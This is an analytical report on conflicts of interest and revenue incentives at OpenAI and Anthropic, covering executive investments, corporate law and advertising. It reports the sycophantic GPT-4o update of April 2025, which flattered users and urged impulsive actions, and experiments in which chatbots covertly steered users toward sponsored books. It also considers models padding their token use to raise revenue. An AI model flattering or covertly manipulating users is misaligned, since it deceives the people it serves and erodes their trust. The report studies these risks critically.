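The new board said it had created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts, and it strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy. According to the *Journal*, the board never disclosed the policy's details. The committee's findings also remained private, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Altman's narrow version of recusal matches what the policy requires.

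### Cerebras and Reddit

Altman has been an investor for nearly a decade in Cerebras, which makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. According to Wallstreetcn, which draws on the *Journal*'s account of court documents, an OpenAI purchase agreement helped Cerebras launch its IPO, and Altman's stake rose more than sixfold in the half-year after December 2025. A contract with such a large customer probably contributed to the rise, as did investors' enthusiasm for AI chips generally. OpenAI also has a sound business reason to want a second source of chips. The prices and performance that other chipmakers offered OpenAI at the time would be the most useful evidence, but they are not public.

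OpenAI agreed to a $200 million deal for data from Reddit, the discussion website, while Altman held a large stake in Reddit. OpenAI's board involved him in the deal rather than having him recuse himself. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

Entities affiliated with Altman owned about 8.7% of Reddit around the time of its 2024 IPO, according to The Motley Fool's *Sam Altman Owns 12.2 Million Shares of Reddit Worth Over $1 Billion* (2026). Their share of the $200 million would be about $17 million, before Reddit's costs. The effect on the share price could matter more, because every $1 rise adds $12.2 million to the stake's value.

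A board can reasonably decide to include a conflicted person in a negotiation because of what he knows. It could also ask him to brief another negotiator and then leave. Altman's account explains why the board wanted his knowledge, but not why it needed him to take part in the negotiations.

### Brockman's stakes

Unlike Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has a direct financial stake in the company. It is worth nearly $30 billion, according to a Reuters report from the trial that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites in a letter to Altman. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. The committee adds that Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund and holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backs.

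These ties limit who can take over when Altman withdraws. If Brockman negotiated with a company the family fund owned, the decision would pass from one person who stood to gain to another. The committee doesn't name the two start-ups or list the fund's holdings, so its letter doesn't show whether Brockman has an interest in Helion. OpenAI would need to find out before letting him take over a deal from Altman.

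### Whether it helps to own no equity

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000. He told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it." The implied argument is that a chief executive who doesn't get richer when his company grows can put its mission first.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for decisions about whether to delay a product for safety. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by $1, each of them would lose roughly $240 million on paper. Altman would lose nothing directly from a similar delay at OpenAI.

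He could still lose indirectly, because his outside investments include Cerebras and Helion, which hope to sell more chips and electricity as AI companies grow. These investments give him an interest in OpenAI's expansion, but a weaker one than an equivalent stake in OpenAI would, because both companies can find other customers.

Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI slightly worsens his conflict of interest in deals between OpenAI and his own companies. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $90 million, Altman, who owns a third of Helion, would gain about $30 million and lose nothing at OpenAI. If he owned 3% of OpenAI, he would lose $2.7 million there and still come out more than $27 million ahead. The two effects would cancel out only if he owned as large a share of OpenAI as of Helion. Giving him OpenAI shares would therefore do little to reduce this conflict, while selling his Helion stake would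 remove it.

Boards of listed companies usually use both remedies, paying top executives partly in shares and barring them from taking significant stakes in outside ventures. Unlike barring outside stakes, paying in shares has a drawback as well as a benefit at a lab that has promised to put its mission ahead of profit, because it aligns executives' interests with those of investors.

### The letters of May 2026

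James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. The committee was investigating whether investments of non-profit money artificially raise the value of companies in which executives have a stake. Comer asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another officer who oversees the audit committee, but didn't ask Altman to testify. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and set a deadline of 22 May.

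The attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana, also Republicans, wrote to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and argued that his lack of equity gave him only "limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance. They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's prospectus closely, because state pension funds could soon own its shares.

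Both letters rely on the *Journal*'s reporting and add little evidence of their own. They also arrived during Musk's trial. Comer had supported Musk's work for the government in 2025, and Musk's critics say that he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But Altman, too, is an ally of President Trump, so the dispute is not clearly partisan. Whatever the senders' motives, the records Comer requested would show how OpenAI handled these deals.

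Chang expects OpenAI's confidential prospectus to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. Wallstreetcn claims that the SEC is already investigating, but this needs confirmation because the attorneys general had only asked for a review.

### How a board should approve a conflicted deal

A careful board starts by finding out how much the executive owns, what he stands to gain from the deal and whether he proposed it. He then withdraws before anyone discusses terms, and someone who doesn't report to him negotiates the deal. Directors with no stake in the outcome decide whether to proceed, after comparing the price with other offers or asking an independent adviser to value the deal. The company later tells its shareholders what it did.

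Delaware law requires less than this. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law covers deals in which their directors or officers have an interest. The section used to do little more than stop courts from cancelling a deal solely because of such an interest. In March 2025, Senate Bill 21 turned it into a safe harbour. If a deal meets any one of three tests, shareholders cannot win damages from the directors or officers, or a court order against the deal, on the basis of the conflict.

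The first test is approval by disinterested directors. They must know the important facts, including any part the conflicted person played in starting or negotiating the deal, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

The second is a vote of disinterested shareholders, who must be properly informed and free from coercion. Approval requires a majority of the votes they cast. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and the conflicted executive owns 20 million. If the owners of 50 million of the other 80 million shares vote, just over 25 million votes are enough to approve the deal, which is less than a third of the disinterested shares.

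A deal that passes neither test can still qualify if it is fair to the company and its shareholders. Under the statute, fairness depends on whether the deal benefits them, whether the conflicted person dealt fairly with the company, and whether the terms resemble those an unconnected party would have offered.

Senate Bill 21 also eased the rules for controlling shareholders. They used to need approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders to get full protection for a deal with the company they control. Either approval is now enough, except when they take the company private. Supporters of the bill wanted more certainty for boards, while critics objected that it would make abuses harder to challenge in court.

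Under Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a conflicted executive can stay in the room while the board considers a deal, as long as the other directors know about his interest and enough of them approve. A company that insists on recusal requires more than Delaware law does.

Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company going public to publicly disclose recent transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest. The company must name the person, describe the interest, state the amount involved and explain its policy for approving such deals.

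The rule generally exempts an interest that comes only from a seat on the other company's board or from owning less than 10% of it. Altman's third of Helion is far above that limit. His 8.7% of Reddit would fall below it, unless relatives or other related parties at OpenAI owned enough to bring the total to 10%. The exemption could also cover OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up. Altman helped start it and sits on its board, but his spokesperson told the *Journal* that he owns none of it.

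### The Helion deals against these steps

| Step | Proposed $500 million investment | Right to buy power |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the board | Taylor calls Altman forthright about his outside interests | The same testimony applies |
| Recusal | Altman made the proposal but says he stayed out of the decision | Altman says he doesn't know the second agreement's details |
| Disinterested review | OpenAI refused, but who decided is not public | Not public |
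| Fairness check | No published valuation; new investors later paid a price 56% lower | Price and terms are not public |
| Public disclosure | Through the press | Through the press and court testimony |

Of the steps for which there is evidence, disclosure has the strongest evidence and recusal the weakest. OpenAI never made the investment, so a shareholder has no completed deal to challenge under section 144.

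The power agreement is different because it went ahead while Altman owned about a third of the other party. Section 144 would protect it if OpenAI's disinterested directors knew about his stake and any role he had in starting the talks, then approved it in good faith. Most of OpenAI's directors are outsiders, so they could probably have approved it without a special committee. If managers signed the agreement without such a vote, OpenAI would have to show that it was fair. That might not be difficult, since a right to buy power commits OpenAI to much less than a purchase does.

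Altman could gain a lot from the Helion contract even if OpenAI pays a fair price. Helion can use the contract to attract investors at no cost to OpenAI, and section 144's fairness test doesn't require Altman to share the benefit. OpenAI could ask for something in return, such as shares in Helion or a lower electricity price, but neither appears in the published reports.

### Outside interests at Anthropic

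Item 404 also requires Anthropic to describe its related-party policy in its prospectus. How well the policy works depends on who applies it, and some of Anthropic's directors hold significant positions elsewhere. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the prospectus, names Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director. If Anthropic negotiated a large contract with Novartis, Narasimhan would have duties to both sides and would need to withdraw.

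Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", a Nasdaq category for companies in which one holder has the main say over the board. It qualifies because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

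A nominating committee normally helps choose directors, including those who may later have to judge an executive's conflict of interest. Amodei's seat gives management some influence over that choice. The trust limits this influence by electing the majority of the board. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, which must still consist of independent directors. Nasdaq requires that committee, or another independent body of the board, to review related-party transactions.

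*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Donating equity can therefore reduce a founder's financial interest without reducing his voting power, which matters because the founders have pledged to give away most of their equity.

### Deals that pass every test

Section 144 and Item 404 exist to protect shareholders from insiders who take the company's money. Suppose OpenAI buys chips from Cerebras at a fair price, Altman withdraws at the start, and independent directors approve the purchase. The extra chips then let OpenAI release a powerful model before its safety team has finished testing it. The purchase would still satisfy Delaware's test, which doesn't cover how the company will use the chips. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public as well as shareholders,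 but section 144's protection doesn't depend on how well they do so.

The rules also apply only when the company is a party to the deal. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion as part of the funding round announced in January 2025. A person familiar with the discussions told the *Journal* that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion investment personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank might have agreed partly to please Altman, and Altman might have felt that he owed SoftBank better terms at OpenAI, though the *Journal* reports neither. OpenAI was not buying anything from Helion in that round, so a policy limited to OpenAI's own contracts with Altman's companies might not have covered the conflict.

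Conflicts of interest can also arise in safety decisions that involve no transaction. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose two members, according to The Standard, are Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the committee had to advise on how strictly Claude should refuse questions about dangerous biology, Narasimhan would have an interest in looser limits, because strict ones could also hinder legitimate drug research. Related-party rules would not require him to withdraw, since the decision would not be a transaction. If he withdrew anyway, Liddell would be the only member left.

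## How the source of revenue shapes the product

Rules on recusal and related parties don't cover most decisions about how a chatbot behaves. Product teams choose how long its answers are, how agreeable it sounds and which products it mentions. Some of those choices earn the lab more than others, depending on how it charges.

### What each way of charging rewards

Under usage pricing, a customer pays for every token (a fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee. Advertisers pay to reach users who may pay nothing themselves.

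Suppose a model could fix a bug with 200,000 tokens but uses 300,000 because it rereads files it doesn't need. Assume the lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $5 per million on computing. Under usage pricing, the wasted 100,000 tokens bring in another $1, of which 50 cents is profit. If a subscriber asks for the same repair, the waste brings in nothing and costs the lab 50 cents. On a service funded by advertising, it also costs 50 cents, though the longer exchange may make room for another advert.

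| | Usage | Subscription | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the lab more | More tasks, and more computing per task | Subscribers who stay and cost little to serve | More time in the chat, and more influence over purchases |
| Where this suits the user | A better model attracts harder, more valuable work | People keep paying for a product they find useful | Free access, and adverts for things the user wants |
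| Where it doesn't | Padded answers and needless attempts | Tight limits, cheaper models, obstacles to leaving | Chats that run on too long, and advice that favours an advertiser |

A subscriber who asks one question a week is more profitable than one who uses the model all day, so labs cap usage, and lowering a cap works like raising the price. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it accidentally deducted too little usage from most subscribers' allowances. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that after the correction, these subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on one version of the model and 25% faster on another. This gave heavy users a reason to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan. OpenAI called it a billing mistake, and Gupta reports nothing that suggests otherwise.

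Subscriptions also reward companies for whatever stops people from cancelling. Usually that is a better product, but a chatbot can also keep subscribers by flattering them, or by remembering so much about them that starting again elsewhere is a nuisance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

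OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

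Giving user feedback more weight can favor flattering answers over honest ones, even if nobody decides that flattery is good. In an example with invented scores, an honest answer gets 8 from the primary signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total and user scores make up the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the primary signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4.

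Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while everyone else kept the old one. Those users seemed to like the update, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

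OpenAI acted on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

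Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. The first promise matters most, because better tests would not have helped if good A/B results could still outweigh what they found.

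OpenAI's account does not show a revenue motive, though a company explaining its own error has little reason to disclose one. The new signal measured approval, and a non-profit that trained its model on the same clicks could have made the same mistake. The A/B tests also tracked usage patterns. The AI newsletter Interconnects interprets these as engagement time, which matters to any company selling subscriptions. Approval, engagement and revenue often rise together, so a team can pursue revenue without mentioning it.

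OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is some evidence against its having knowingly sacrificed users' welfare for growth, although it might also have lost subscribers by keeping such an obviously flattering model. Launch documents forecasting higher retention from the update would be much better evidence of a revenue motive. OpenAI's published material shows that managers trusted a metric that tracked user approval over their own experts.

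### Advertising in ChatGPT

The companies now trying adverts in chatbots previously called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). OpenAI also postponed its advertising plans on 2 December 2025, when it declared a "code red" and put ChatGPT's core quality ahead of advertising, shopping agents and several other projects, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

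Six weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test adverts after all. The test began in the United States in February. Adverts appear on the free version and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. Free users can avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan than Go or, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI says that it labels adverts, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. It also says that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

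| When in 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Within six weeks of launch | $100 million | United States |
| End of August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries, tens of thousands of advertisers |
| November | $2 billion | – |
| 30 November, one day only | $3 billion | About 90 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers |

The first figure comes from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion*. The August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), except the number of countries, which comes from Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the later revenue figures, and 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* reports her remarks on the number of countries and advertisers.

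The $3 billion figure is revenue from a single day, Cyber Monday, multiplied to cover a full year. Retailers advertise heavily that day, so revenue on an ordinary day is probably lower. Friar said she did not want to "oversell it", but *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the figure without her qualification.

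In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the first figure. Its advertising revenue for 2026 would be only about $1.4 billion even under the generous assumption that it earned at the $1 billion annual rate from February to August, the $2 billion rate in September and October, and the Cyber Monday rate throughout November and December.

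ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year is $2.50 per user, and $100 billion from the same number of users would be about $83 each. OpenAI can close some of that gap by attracting more users, but it will probably also need to show more adverts or charge more for each one. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses already carry an advert, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. That seems high for adverts that appear only when someone wants to buy something, and Asianet Newsable got the figure second-hand from Barron's.

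To charge more, OpenAI has to convince advertisers that its adverts change what people buy. Days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no such results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responds to these doubts with success stories, like an online shop that earned back three times its spending over 28 days, but these are weak evidence because OpenAI chose them.

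OpenAI also plans to let businesses reach consumers in "more native ways". In advertising, "native" usually describes a format that resembles the material around it. OpenAI could develop such formats without changing ChatGPT's answers, but the more an advert resembles an answer, the less the separation between them protects the user. There is no evidence so far that OpenAI has let an advertiser influence an answer, though the revenue projection gives it a growing reason to do so.

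### Anthropic's refusal and its own incentive

Anthropic keeps adverts out of Claude, and its first Super Bowl campaign centred on criticism of OpenAI's decision to run them. Refusing adverts costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Usage-based sales made up about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion revenue in 2025.

Charging by the token gives Anthropic a financial stake in how many tokens a task takes. An engineer who leaves Claude working on a program for an hour can see the bill but can't easily tell whether the job needed the whole hour. But businesses compare bills, and a rival model that does the same work with fewer tokens costs less even at the same price per token.

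A shortage of computing capacity also weakens the incentive to pad responses. Anthropic says demand exceeds its capacity, and while that lasts, tokens wasted on one customer are tokens it could have sold to another. But Anthropic has committed to pay for much more computing whether or not it uses it. If demand ever falls short, idle chips will cost almost as much as busy ones, so nearly all the revenue from extra tokens will be profit, and the incentive to pad will be much stronger than it is now.

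No published evidence shows that Anthropic lengthens Claude's work to raise revenue. Anthropic sells Claude both by the token and by subscription, so one could test for this by giving the same model the same task under each plan. If Claude consistently used more tokens when the customer paid per token, the difference would need an explanation.

### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Salvi and colleagues measured how well a chatbot can sell, and their study made it clearer how much users depend on OpenAI's promise to keep adverts out of answers. They recruited 2,012 people who often read e-books, and each chose one book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the titles at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3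 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two from Chinese companies, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
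| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first in a chat did not significantly increase how often participants picked them, compared with placing them high on a search page. Telling the model to promote them nearly tripled the rate. The labels and warning reduced it by 5.7 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

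The models persuaded people because the researchers instructed them to, so the experiment is evidence of what a chatbot could do for a sponsor, not of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's stated policy most resembles the condition in which the chatbot described every book neutrally, which had only a small effect. As long as OpenAI keeps to that policy, users avoid most of the influence the researchers measured. If OpenAI let advertisers shape the answers, labels alone would probably not protect users much.

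Claude was among the models in the experiment that persuaded participants when instructed to. A lab such as Anthropic, which sells no adverts, can therefore still supply the model behind another company's sales assistant and earn usage fees from it.

Whether the persuasion harmed anyone is less clear. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that such experiments measure which product people select, not how well it serves them. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average as good as the rest, but a real company might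 pay most to promote something that few people would otherwise choose.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, consider cases where favouring the sponsor would leave the user worse off, such as when a sponsored product is more expensive than an otherwise equal one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats their four experiments on a larger set of twelve models. A short user request for a table removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, so the models could evidently make recommendations without favouring the sponsor.

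This defence works only if the user suspects something. In the main persuasion group of the book experiment, only about 22% of participants reported noticing any bias. *Just Ask for a Table* also makes an exception for sponsored products that are harmful in themselves, a problem that teaching people to ask for comparisons does not solve.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is decent evidence that the adverts don't annoy people, but it does little to show that answers remain independent, because people can't lose trust over steering they don't notice. In the book experiment, chatbot users were more satisfied than search users, even when the chatbot was steering them.

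*TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, explains why A/B tests have the same weakness. If a chatbot steers a traveller to an unsuitable hotel that pays a higher commission, the test records a booking, just as it would for a good recommendation. A better check would be to ask the same model the same questions on ChatGPT's free and ad-free plans, before and after a company starts advertising, and compare how often the answers favour that company.

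### How a growth target reaches a product team

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo on 3 December 2026 that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's "north star", the measure that guides the others. He wanted employees to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He wrote that counts of weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue", as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Only about 100 million of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), so a typical new user costs OpenAI money straight away and may never bring much in.

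OpenAI was also behind its own target, ending November with annualised revenue of $50 billion. That was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, which must have been about $62 billion. The *Journal*'s sources blamed much of the shortfall on the weak reception of GPT-6.2.

A change of metric can alter which projects go ahead. For example, a team working on medical questions might have time either to make ChatGPT less overconfident about drug doses for everyone or to build a record-keeping tool that hospitals would pay for. The team has some reason to choose the first if it is judged on weekly users, because people may leave a chatbot that misleads them, but it will find the hospital tool easier to justify if it is judged on revenue. Brockman acknowledged the trade-off, writing that OpenAI would sometimes build for customers who can pay "before we can bring it to everyone", according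 to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He argued that their payments help make the same abilities cheaper for others later, which is plausible for a hospital tool but doesn't help someone who gets a wrong dose in the meantime.

Time-discounting means valuing future revenue less than revenue today. At an assumed rate of 20% a year, $100 million is worth about $91 million today if it is due in six months and about $69 million if it is due in two years. Discounting at that rate would seldom change which project a company chooses. Brockman's advice on timing may matter more. He wrote that most projects should aim for about six months, because two years is "an eternity in AI". Work that is slow to produce returns, such as earning a reputation for reliable advice, is hard to defend on that schedule. He made exceptions for long-term investments such as drug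 development and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier.

Companies can delay launches as well as bring them forward. During its code red of December 2025, OpenAI delayed a new source of revenue so that staff could improve ChatGPT, and it has also delayed frontier models over safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, halfway through the quarter in which it was missing its target, but the timing alone doesn't show that it chose the date because of the target.

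Brockman also told staff to "resist those [pressures] which get in the way of the mission" and promised to keep safety and security part of everything OpenAI does. But in the published passages, he names a metric for revenue and none for the mission. A product manager can estimate how much a feature will earn, but has no agreed way to weigh that against the harm it might do. The memo is too recent to know how teams will act on it. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

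The published passages don't mention pay, but many employees own shares in OpenAI, so they gain from its growth even if they get no bonus for meeting targets. Its latest financing valued the company at $1.25 trillion, or $25 for every dollar of annualised revenue. At that ratio, the $12 billion missing from the quarter's target would be worth about $300 billion to shareholders. The real effect is probably smaller, because investors consider much more than one quarter's sales. Even so, an expert tester who thinks a model feels slightly off may own shares that would fall if OpenAI held the model back.

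## Large customers, access to models and terms of use

A customer that supplies a tenth of a lab's revenue can make specific requests, whereas a revenue target puts general pressure on the lab's staff. Reuters reports that two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026, the five biggest customers together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

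Anthropic took in about $33.3 billion in those nine months, so the five customers paid it roughly $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion each on average. It now depends less on any one customer, because five supply the share of revenue that two supplied in 2025. But if an average customer among the five left, Anthropic would lose about three times what either of its two biggest customers spent in 2025. Anthropic expects to keep earning much of its revenue from a few customers, and warns that some of them may come to account for a larger share.

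### What a large buyer can ask for

Suppose a bank spends $1.5 billion a year on Claude and threatens to leave unless it gets 10% off. The discount would cost Anthropic $150 million a year. The cost of refusing depends on whether Anthropic has spare computing capacity. If other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic can sell them whatever the bank gives up, so it would lose little if the bank left. If the computers would otherwise sit idle, Anthropic would lose nearly the whole $1.5 billion, because it has to pay its suppliers either way. While capacity is still short, Anthropic's big customers probably have less bargaining power than their spending suggests. They would gain power in a slowdown, when Anthropic would most need their money.

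The bank could also ask for reserved capacity, which during a shortage leaves less for other customers or Anthropic's own researchers. It could ask for a feature that would occupy engineers for months, or for an exception to the usage policy, the lab's list of things customers may not do with its models. An exception may have no immediate downside for the lab, and any harm may fall on people who have no part in the contract.

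All these requests are harder to refuse when customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, many of Anthropic's customers can. The bank can threaten to leave whenever it wants something, which it could not credibly do before 2029 if it had promised to spend $1.5 billion a year until then.

Customers depend on their suppliers too. In a Zapier survey of 500 US executives, cited by ITPro, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects other companies' products, so it has a commercial interest in executives worrying about this. The biggest customers can best afford a second supplier, so this dependence probably protects a lab more against pressure from small customers than from large ones.

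### Who gets scarce capacity and new models

A lab that is short of computing capacity can ration it by price, reserve it for customers who commit to a minimum, or cap how much each customer uses per minute. According to Financial Express, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may fail to serve customers adequately or to train competitive models if it allocates its computing capacity badly. Serving the best-paying customers first is ordinary business and is improper only if the lab has promised that capacity to someone else.

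Labs can also give some customers early access to a model. The reason may be commercial, as with the early access that OpenAI reportedly offered private equity investors, or it may be safety. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a software company fix them or a criminal exploit them, so a lab might give software companies access first. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "trusted access programs" designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and admits that it may misjudge which capabilities to restrict.

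In both cases, outsiders see a short list of organisations using a model that nobody else can get. Some details would help them tell the two cases apart.

| | Commercial priority | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Those who spend or promise the most | Those who pass checks on identity, security and purpose |
| Effect of paying more | A better place in the queue | None |
| What the lab holds back | Speed, volume or the whole model | Mainly the dangerous capabilities |
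| What ends the restriction | More computing, or the public launch | Better safeguards or reassuring tests |

The most useful evidence would be the lab's record of whom it turned away. If volunteers who maintain free security software got a model at no charge while a big-spending retailer was refused, the safety explanation would be convincing. An access list full of rich companies is not suspicious in itself, because such companies run much of the software that most needs protecting. A lab can also restrict a model for good safety reasons and still charge more for it because few people can have it.

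According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's checks on customers vary with the channel they use to get access. There may be technical reasons for this. But if a customer Anthropic would refuse to serve directly could get the same capability through a reseller, the restriction would depend more on how Anthropic sells the model than on how dangerous the customer is.

Governments can restrict access as well. Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra told ITPro that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and that the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone. He said even the biggest customers could not buy an exemption.

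### Customers that compete with their supplier

Windsurf and Cursor are coding tools that let programmers choose among several labs' models. Such tools are valuable customers for the labs. If one lab buys a tool, the others have to decide whether to keep selling model access to a competitor, which could learn from their models or drop them later.

In June 2025, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was considering buying the company, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Two months later, it cut off OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. AI Central attributes both decisions to Anthropic's rule against using Claude to build competing AI systems. But Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a more openly commercial explanation for the Windsurf decision at the time, saying that it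 would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* traces Cursor's sale to SpaceX to an April 2026 partnership, which gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, and said it would give Cursor no new models before then.

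OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI added that its coming model, Astra, was powerful enough to require more care over who used it. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor was acquired.

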